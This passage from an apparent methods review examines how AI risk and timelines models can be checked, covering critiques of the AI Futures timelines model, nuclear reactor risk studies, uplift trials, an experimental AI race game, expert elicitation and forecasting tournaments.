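Lifland and Kokotajlo rely mainly on an argument from definition. They measure a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If developers can build such a system with finite resources, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They also argue that very long tasks all draw on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 may be easier than extending it from one minute to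 two.

titotal finds an infinite horizon absurd, since it seems to describe a task that would take a person forever. On Lifland and Kokotajlo's definition it only means that no human task is too long, which is less strange. But even if they are right about where the curve ends, the argument does not fix when the bend starts or how sharp it is. Lifland tested this by estimating how hard successive doublings would be before looking at what the estimates implied. They suggested that the chosen curve is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple.

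The forecasters withdrew a third argument after titotal refuted it without any new data. The original write-up noted that companies had begun releasing AI systems sooner after finishing them, and took this as a reason to expect faster growth. In fact, as titotal pointed out, it is a reason to expect slower growth. Suppose a company finishes two systems a year apart and releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The releases are only six months apart, so a trend based on release dates makes progress look twice as fast as it was.

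### Where the code and the write-up disagreed

The write-up described the model mostly in words, with almost no equations, so titotal had to read the code to work out what the model did. The code differed from the write-up in several places.

**The speed-up from AI assistance.** The model multiplies the pace of research by a factor that rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5, in Lifland's median estimate, when the superhuman coder arrives. The program interpolated between the logarithms of these two numbers, which halfway gives

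√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

titotal ran the calculation backwards and found that the factor fell below 1 in earlier years. This would mean that researchers had once worked more slowly with AI than they would have without it, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which halfway gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Correcting this one line delays the median arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months.

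The second method, which the forecasters preferred, starts from the date when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, with an 80 percent range from early 2026 to early 2027. The program used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves instead of this curve, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that the write-up listed these dates and gave reasons for adjusting the fit, but they accept that the write-up was not clear enough.

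A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling was 15 percent easier than the last, rather than 10 percent, which would shorten the limit from 45 months to 30. The forecasters later found that the graph's code instead applied the 15 percent to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. They apologised and published a revised graph. They add that the original curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical runs, so comparing new AI systems with that curve had understated the evidence for early dates.

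titotal also objected to the label "exponential", because those runs grow faster than exponentially once the research speed-up is included. The forecasters added a qualifier.

### The "least bad" model

titotal concluded that the model was bad and that nobody should base life decisions on it, since it had neither strong theory nor much data behind it. In their first reply, in June 2025, the forecasters called it the "least bad" timelines model available and gave two reasons for publishing one. It let readers see where the dates in the scenario came from, so that critics could attack specific steps, and it gave other modellers something to improve on. Lifland and Kokotajlo later added that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better. They compare the exercise to war games about Taiwan, which nobody expects to predict a war accurately.

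They had offered money for corrections and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. These corrections and a few of their own moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

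The episode supports their claim that publishing a model exposes it to correction. A stranger found a nine-month error by reading the code, and nobody could have found it from just a statement that superhuman coders would probably arrive in 2027. But almost a million visitors had come to the scenario's web page in its first weeks, before titotal's critique appeared, and many of them probably never saw the corrections.

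Some readers were not satisfied with "least bad". One argued that forecasters who choose both the curve and the parameters that affect it most by intuition might as well draw the graph by hand. Another thought the model had never been the source of the forecast, and was only used to check that a view formed on other grounds did not clash with known trends. That seems a fair description of how the model can be useful, but many readers would have inferred a larger role from the simulations and charts.

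A separate defence is that even rough evidence about AI timelines is worth having, so the model need not be accurate. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. A person who refuses to think about AI timelines is in effect assuming that they are long. Others made the same point about AI policy, where the best plan for the next three years may differ so much from the best plan for the next thirty that no compromise between them is safe.

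How rough the model can be depends on the decision it informs. Correcting the bugs and omissions would not have changed the decision of someone willing to act on a 10 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, but it would have reversed the decision of someone who needed a 50 percent chance.

### The successor keeps the curve

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the choice of research directions, and how fast AI will improve after that. It drops the old model's RE-Bench step but still extrapolates METR's time horizons. With median parameters, it forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the superexponential version of the old model.

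The group traces the five-year difference to four changes:

- about two years from a smaller research speed-up before the superhuman coder arrives;
- about one year from updated parameter estimates;
- about one year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff;
- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need.

Part of the two-year change came from an assumption the forecasters had not noticed they were making, that software progress does not get harder as it goes on. The group says improvements to the modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. In January 2026 it corrected its published comparison of the two models, which moved the new dates slightly.

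The new model keeps the superexponential curve but defines it in terms of effective compute. Lifland's median estimate is that each doubling of the horizon needs 8 percent less growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten, than the one before. The total growth needed for all the doublings is still finite, at 12.5 times what the first one needs, so the horizon still becomes infinite. The date when that happens now depends on how fast companies can add computing power and improve algorithms. Users who reject the argument for the curve can switch to exponential growth. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, that switch delays the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

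METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that this one parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049, and that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine its value. Its model uses 8 parameters instead of the successor's 33 and leaves out superexponential growth.

The two models also differ on points that the structural tests are meant to settle. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 105 percent. Such a curve never quite reaches its ceiling, so the ceiling must be above 100 percent for the share to reach 100. METR calls the 105 percent figure somewhat arbitrary, and it has no obvious real-world meaning. METR's own curve has a ceiling of 100 percent, which implies that AI will never automate all of AI research. METR describes this as a deliberately conservative assumption.

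An extreme-conditions test compares a model's behavior with what people expect, and Lifland and METR also disagree about what to expect if computing power became unlimited while the number of researchers stayed the same. Lifland thought it implausible that progress would become unlimited and chose a formula that rules this out. METR finds it less implausible and uses a simpler formula that allows it, adding that the choice hardly affects the results over the period in question.

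### Passing is weak evidence

According to Barlas, it is a very weak result when a statistical test finds no conflict between a model and the data. titotal's critique contains an example. It fits two curves to METR's measurements. Both have three adjustable parameters, grow faster than an exponential, and match the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A reviewer who checked the units and code of both would find no reason to prefer either.

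More measurements at longer horizons could distinguish between such curves, but they are expensive because METR has to design longer tasks and pay people to complete them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up on them by 2027, perhaps just when forecasters most needed to know whether the trend was bending upwards.

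## Checking models against history and experiments

Modellers cannot score estimates of AI catastrophe risk against outcomes, but they can check how well the same methods have worked in other fields and test individual parts of an AI risk model by experiment. Nuclear power offers the longest record of how the methods have performed in another field.

### What the reactor studies got right

In 1966 General Electric argued that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophic failure. According to *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014), the company reasoned that three major subsystems would all have to fail, and that each would fail only once in a hundred years. Multiplying the three annual probabilities of 0.01 gives one in a million, provided that no single event can disable all three subsystems.

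The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a far more thorough attempt, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. The study combined event trees and fault trees for American plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Two years later, the NRC asked a group with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study.

*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found the reactor study's method sound but could not determine whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study gave no credit for operators who improvise during an accident and often used the cautious values that regulators prefer, which raised the estimate. It also dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems and may have missed some accident sequences, which would have lowered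 the estimate. The reviewers could not weigh these errors against each other, but they were sure that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty.

The NRC accepted the criticism and told its staff to use such methods with caution. About two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a later NRC history, points out that the 1975 study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and that both played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the method gradually came back into use.

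This was a success, but a limited one, because small leaks and human error cover a large share of what can go wrong in a reactor, and one accident is a small sample. The study had also concluded that fires and earthquakes added very little to the total risk, but the reviewers were unconvinced. In 2011, an earthquake and the tsunami it caused led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. The site had 13 backup generators, Raju notes, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that 12 would fail in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

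### Predicted and observed accidents

Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years of operation up to the end of 2012, or about one in every 1,900. Companies planning to build reactors in India quoted far lower rates. The French company Areva's figure was 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. At that rate, the expected number of accidents worldwide by the end of 2012 would have been 0.01. Raju concludes with very high confidence that the industry's analyses are wrong, and finds that this holds even if safety has improved exponentially over time.

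The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the predictions concern new designs and the accidents happened in older ones. It would be fairer to compare the 1975 estimate with the American plants it was meant for. By the end of 2012 these had run for roughly 3,800 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 implies 0.19 core melts. There was one. The chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.19) ≈ 17%

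so the American record does not refute the study, though it hardly confirms it either. Areva's figure is beyond any direct test. By the same reasoning as for quiet years without an AI catastrophe, it would take more than four million reactor-years without an accident to support it at 95 percent confidence.

Critics raised a similar complaint after Fukushima. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) report in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that NRC commissioner George Apostolakis thought this complaint rested on an oversimplified analysis. They add that the NRC never bases a decision on a risk assessment alone.

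There was more agreement that the study understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc., a consultancy, replied to the review in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. It defended the 1975 study by arguing that the study's average was probably too high by a factor of 12, but it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, accepted only that the error bars were "perhaps understated", according to *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number.

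The nuclear engineers had failure records for pumps and valves but still misjudged their uncertainty. AI risk modellers have no such records for most of their inputs, so they should expect to do worse. For such cases, Lewis and colleagues advised using the trees to map how an accident could unfold, stating the limits of knowledge, and giving at most rough bounds for what nobody can quantify.

### Running energy models on the past

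*Evaluating Process-Based Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change Mitigation* (Wilson, Kriegler and colleagues, 2017) describes several hindcasts, or backtests, of energy and land-use models. Modellers simulated energy use in American buildings from 1995 to 2010, transport energy in Western Europe from 1970 to 2003, and the Indian economy's response to rising oil prices from 2003 to 2006. The results led them to revise their assumptions in all three cases.

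That is a good reason to run hindcasts. But once modellers have fitted a model to a period, they can no longer use that period to test it. They need to hold some data back or check outputs they didn't use for fitting.

SIMPLE, a deliberately simple model of world agriculture, did better. It reproduced global trends in cropland, production, yields and prices from 1961 to 2006, and researchers then used it to examine assumptions hidden in larger models.

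Old projections provide another check, since the modellers could not have known the outcome. In the late 1990s, modellers published scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without new climate policy. Actual emissions after 2000 were near the top of the range, which suggests that the range was too narrow.

A mismatch can be hard to interpret, though. Many energy models calculate the cheapest path to a target, which real economies don't follow. Some models advance in steps of ten years, so they cannot reproduce an oil shock. The inputs may also be wrong, particularly before the 1970s, when few countries collected energy data systematically. *GATE*, the model of AI and economic growth, would have the first problem. If its ideal planner invested more in chips in 2020 than companies did, the technology equations might be wrong, or the mismatch might come only from the assumption that investors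 plan perfectly.

### Two scenarios that fit the same past

A good match is also ambiguous, because different structures or parameter values can produce the same output, which modellers call equifinality. Later checks of World3, the system-dynamics model behind *The Limits to Growth*, illustrate this.

In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared World3's scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000. The closest match was the "standard run", in which industrial output and population collapse during the twenty-first century as resources run short. Many readers thought this vindicated the model. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data, using ten variables and four scenarios. This time, two scenarios other than the standard run matched best. One assumed twice the resources and ended in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumed rapid technological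 progress and showed declines but no collapse.

Fifty years of data had therefore not settled whether the model implied a collapse. The most optimistic of the four scenarios fitted worst, but even it was often not far from the data. The scenarios diverge mainly after 2020, so most of the data came from years when they were hardest to tell apart. The objection that the model leaves out the effect of prices also remained, because a model without prices can follow a trend until scarcity begins to matter.

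The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose that annual losses from a type of cyberattack double after criminals begin to use AI. One modeller attributes this to a rise in the number of attackers from 200 to 400, out of 500 people who might ever attempt such a crime. Another keeps the number at 200 and raises the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent. Both models fit the losses exactly, but recruitment can raise losses by only another 25 percent in the first, while the success rate could still rise fiftyfold in the second.

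Data on attempts would distinguish the two models, because attempts double in the first and stay level in the second. Modellers should therefore compare several outputs with the historical record, not just the total. However, failed attempts leave fewer records than any other part of cybercrime.

### Why AI incidents make a poor test

AI has a history of smaller harms, and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classifies more than 1,400 reported incidents. In principle, a modeller could run a cyber model with inputs from 2023 and compare its output with actual losses in 2024. SaferAI published its nine cyber models before making any comparison of this kind.

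Jackson and colleagues explain why checking a model against past incidents would be difficult. Incident reports often establish that an attack happened, but not which tools the attacker used or what the AI system contributed. The main databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role even when another source has confirmed it. Estimates of damage for similar events vary widely between sources. Reporting is also selective, and developers have reasons to publicise successes rather than failures.

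Selective reporting can create a trend where there is none. If the number of incidents stays the same but victims report 10 percent of them one year and 20 percent the next, the recorded number doubles. In a backtest against those records, a model that correctly predicted a flat trend would fail and one that predicted a doubling would pass.

Measuring uplift also requires a baseline without AI, which is disappearing as attackers and everyone else build AI into their ordinary work. Suppose that AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent, but 60 percent of the attackers an analyst classes as not using AI are using it. That group's average success rate is then 1.6 percent, so the analyst will conclude that AI raises success by a quarter when it actually doubles it. Jackson and colleagues expect that recruiting people for experiments may eventually be the only way to estimate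 uplift.

### How dated forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check because they concern test scores and release dates rather than disasters. They matter to risk models that use a capability trend as an input.

In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, their median forecast was about 13 percent. The actual score was 50 percent, well outside the range they had considered likely.

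The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. When the project graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in early 2026, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that ratio held for the whole scenario, events predicted for the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029.

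The group deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, and for publishing the result. But the result covers only one year of a scenario whose most important claim is that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. A forecaster who expected steady progress and one who expected a sharp acceleration later could both have predicted 2025 fairly well. The group also graded its own forecasts, and the grade depends on how it combined very different measures.

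### Trials of what AI adds

Experiments can supply the baseline that incident records lack. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare how well the two groups do. Randomisation matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than those who don't.

Two biology trials published in 2026 show how much the choice of task affects the result. In one, the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 6.9.

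The research organisation Active Site tested practical work instead. In mid-2025 it had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks modelled on steps in building a virus. About 5 percent of the group with language models (roughly four people) completed the core sequence, compared with almost 7 percent of the group with only the internet (roughly five people). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success by a factor of 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 2.6, which is consistent with anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit.

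A modeller who had used the computer trial to set the uplift for laboratory work would have chosen a factor of 4.2, well outside the range from the laboratory. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of check, but the modeller has to do it before building the trial data into the model. A parameter set from the trial will automatically agree with it, so comparing the two afterwards doesn't test the model.

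Trials of novice hackers could test a cyber model in the same way. Suppose the model assumes that AI raises novices' chance of breaking into a practice network from 10 to 20 percent. Researchers give 100 people an AI system and 100 people none, and the results match the prediction exactly. The 95 percent interval for the difference would still run from about 0 to 20 percentage points, so the trial would barely rule out that AI has no effect. Checking a success rate of 1 percent would take thousands of participants. Trials are therefore most useful for the easier stages of an attack and can't practically measure the rare successes that cause most of the damage.

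A trial can also reveal that informed people are wrong about the direction of an effect. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, but tasks on which they could use it took 19 percent longer. The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. The gap between expectation and result is more worrying for risk models, because most of them rely on such expectations.

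When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The tasks that remained were probably those where AI helped least, and even a randomised trial could not measure how long the withheld tasks would take without AI.

### People in the idealised AI race

Researchers have also tested models' assumptions about behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han turned the race model by Han, Pereira and colleagues into a game in which two people recruited online each play a company competing for technological supremacy.

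In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 unit of money that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

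A player who won or tied the race could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game, but the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

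The team recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions, starting from the second round.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe.

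The first result is striking because the incentives were so different. Two players who always chose safe development could each expect to earn 59 units. The table gives the equivalent figure for two players who always chose unsafe development, and shows how often the team's revised model predicts unsafe choices if people strongly favour high-earning strategies.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected earnings if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices in the model | Unsafe choices by people |
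|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | nearly all | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | most | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | almost none | 56% |

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Many played unsafe in the first round and then responded to their opponent. The revised model therefore included strategies that copy the opponent's last move, and implied that a lower risk would produce a clearer difference. People in the new group did play unsafe more often, by about 8 percentage points.

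Even that difference is uncertain. The team ran the three groups one after another, between June 2024 and July 2025, rather than randomly assigning people from a single pool. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant once the team controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

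The revised model fits the data best when payoffs hardly influence which strategies spread. At the fitted setting, a player who sees someone else earn 50 units more has a 62 percent chance of copying that person's strategy, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With the stronger setting used for the table, copying would be practically certain. A model can match almost any moderate level of unsafe play if it makes behaviour random enough, so this fit only weakly supports the model's account of why people take risks.

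The opponent's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In one analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent more than doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe development in the next round. But in the type of analysis the team had preregistered, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence for its role is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers excluded each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to continue unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these findings as exploratory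 and warn against interpreting them as causal.

The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that actors respond smoothly to the size of their own risk, and so supports the thresholds in the original race model. It doesn't show how AI companies would behave, because the players were strangers competing for a few pounds and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. It also doesn't test the model's imitation process, because each participant played only one race and never saw how other pairs had done.

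### Joining the tested parts

Jackson and colleagues call this approach partial validation, because each experiment checks one component and nobody checks the whole model, so errors can remain in the connections between components.

Suppose half of the novices succeed in each of three separate trials, each testing a different stage of an attack. Multiplying the results gives a 12.5 percent chance of completing the whole attack. But if the same talented half would succeed at every stage, the right answer is 50 percent. Researchers can't tell these two cases apart using trials with different participants, however large the trials are. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be linked like this, and one with ten parameters has 45, so researchers can't test every pair separately. They can ask the same people to attempt the whole sequence, as Active Site did, but that is slower and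 more expensive, and too few people may finish to measure an effect.

Adversaries who adapt are harder to include in trials. Most trials hold the defences fixed, while a real attack can last for weeks, with each side reacting to the other. Researchers could add a live team of defenders to a practice network. But the researchers would still be choosing the target, whereas real criminals who meet a well-defended bank can attack a hospital instead.

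## Expert judgement in place of data

Modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and quantities from specialists, to estimate figures that trials cannot provide. Trials can show how much AI helps a novice with one stage of an attack, but they cannot count the criminals who will attempt that attack next year or measure the damage from an AI system that nobody has built.

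### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

SaferAI used the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) for its cyber models. Each expert first works alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values for each quantity before a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to set too narrow a range around it.

The organisers then collate the answers and bring the experts together to discuss the largest disagreements. In SaferAI's workshop, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) led this discussion. Afterwards, each expert estimates again alone. They don't have to agree or change their minds. The discussion should resolve disagreements caused by misread questions, so that only real ones remain.

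How the organisers combine the answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose eight of nine experts expect 20 attacks a year and the ninth expects 2,000. The median is 20 and the mean is 240. Murray and colleagues summarised the first round by its median to limit the influence of outliers, but their final simulation draws on every expert equally often. In this example, its average would be 240, and the ninth expert's estimate would account for more than 90 percent of that.

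Some critics would show experts an AI system and ask them directly for the expected annual damage, instead of breaking the risk into steps and asking about each one. Defenders of the narrower questions reply that experts agree on them more readily. But agreement on every step is not very reassuring if the same experts would disagree about the total, because they may be rejecting the way the modeller combined the steps. Asking the same experts about both the steps and the total would reveal such a disagreement.

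### Weighting experts by known answers

SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises for practice but gave every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer about ten "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below with a probability of 5, 50 and 95 percent. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45 percent in each of the middle two and 5 percent in the highest. Cooke measures the mismatch as

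I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the expected share. With N seed questions, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is well calibrated. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here are two hypothetical experts who answered ten seed questions.

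| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest interval | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's 90 percent ranges missed six answers out of ten. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Narrow ranges might double or triple Expert B's information score, but that can't make up for a calibration score more than 400 times lower. Organisers can also set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight.

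This assumes that skill on the seed questions carries over to the questions of interest. Questions about last year's ransomware attacks would test knowledge of cybercrime, but not the ability to judge what criminals could do with a future AI system. Questions about unpublished results from uplift trials would come closer to testing that ability. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for such trials in advance, and those predictions could also serve as seed questions.

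### Rewards when no answer exists

Other schemes score forecasters against each other rather than against known answers. In reciprocal scoring, which the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of a separate group. The method assumes that the truth is the easiest point for the two groups to converge on, so forecasters can best predict the other group's median by working out the right answer. This fails if forecasters already know what the other group tends to believe. Someone who privately puts a risk at 10 percent but expects the other group's median to be 2 percent does best by reporting 2 percent.

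The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks respondents for their own answer and for the share of people who will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and respondents earn a further reward for predicting the shares well. Suppose 30 percent of respondents say that a risk exceeds a limit, and the group predicted 20 percent. A "yes" answer then scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and a "no" answer scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

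Prelec's proof that honest answers earn the highest expected score assumes a large group whose members share the same prior beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A panel of nine experts is small enough that one person's answer changes the share giving that answer by 11 percentage points. Shared prior beliefs are also doubtful, because people who work on AI risk often belong to camps with very different outlooks. Even when the assumptions hold, the method only gives people a reason to report what they believe, and the whole group's beliefs can be wrong.

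### Nine experts and one reviewer

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom worked on its ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues call these nine a convenience sample. People who already cared about AI-enabled attacks may have been more willing to give weeks of their time, although it is hard to say whether that would raise or lower the estimates.

The team had no outcomes to score the experts against, so it checked whether their stated uncertainty made sense. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to doubt it and should give a wider range. For each expert, the team calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group mean. The correlations averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so at least one expert was about as sure of unusual estimates as of conventional ones. The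 team points out that this does not measure accuracy, because all nine experts could be far from the truth.

The individual answers also contained apparent mistakes. One expert's estimate for the case with AI assistance was a third of the baseline, which suggests that the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of AI capability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable.

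Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad baseline figures. They sent one cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them.

| Stage of the attack | Team's estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
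| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files for extortion | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false values, but this is not enough to support the team's conclusion that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. He knew in advance that some values might be false, and the published log omits his verdicts on the nine genuine ones. A reviewer choosing at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of including all three false values if he objected to three values, and a 1 in 11 chance if he objected to six. If he objected to all twelve, the result is no evidence that he could tell false values from genuine ones.

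Even if he accepted all nine genuine values, his result could be luck, since a reviewer who notices only 37 percent of such errors would catch three out of three about one time in twenty. The result also applies only to this reviewer and to errors of 20 to 65 percentage points. Testing one specialist can show that a specialist is able to notice large errors, but not how often specialists do. His suggestion of 60 percent for the first stage was also higher than the team's own estimate, so the false figure may have influenced him even as he rejected it. The three figures were "false" only in the sense that they differed from the team's estimates, and the team had labelled the sources for all three estimates as weak.

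### What a tournament has shown so far

Larger groups disagree too. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The organisers tested whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and found that on AI they mostly could not.

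Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

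| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one event than to four independent ones. Each alone favours the experts by a factor of only two to four, whereas four independent events would favour them by a factor of about 65. The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general, and on the cost of green hydrogen their optimism made them less accurate. The median expert had expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

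Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and it would do just as well on questions about catastrophe until a catastrophe occurred. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

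Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. Reweighting the participants by their scores so far, an approach similar to Cooke's method, would therefore leave the spread of extinction estimates much the same. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, participants could revise their answers after seeing the earlier answers and anonymous reasons. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

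The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations added no new AI safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, that figure fell to 12 percent, and five risks stayed above 10 percent.

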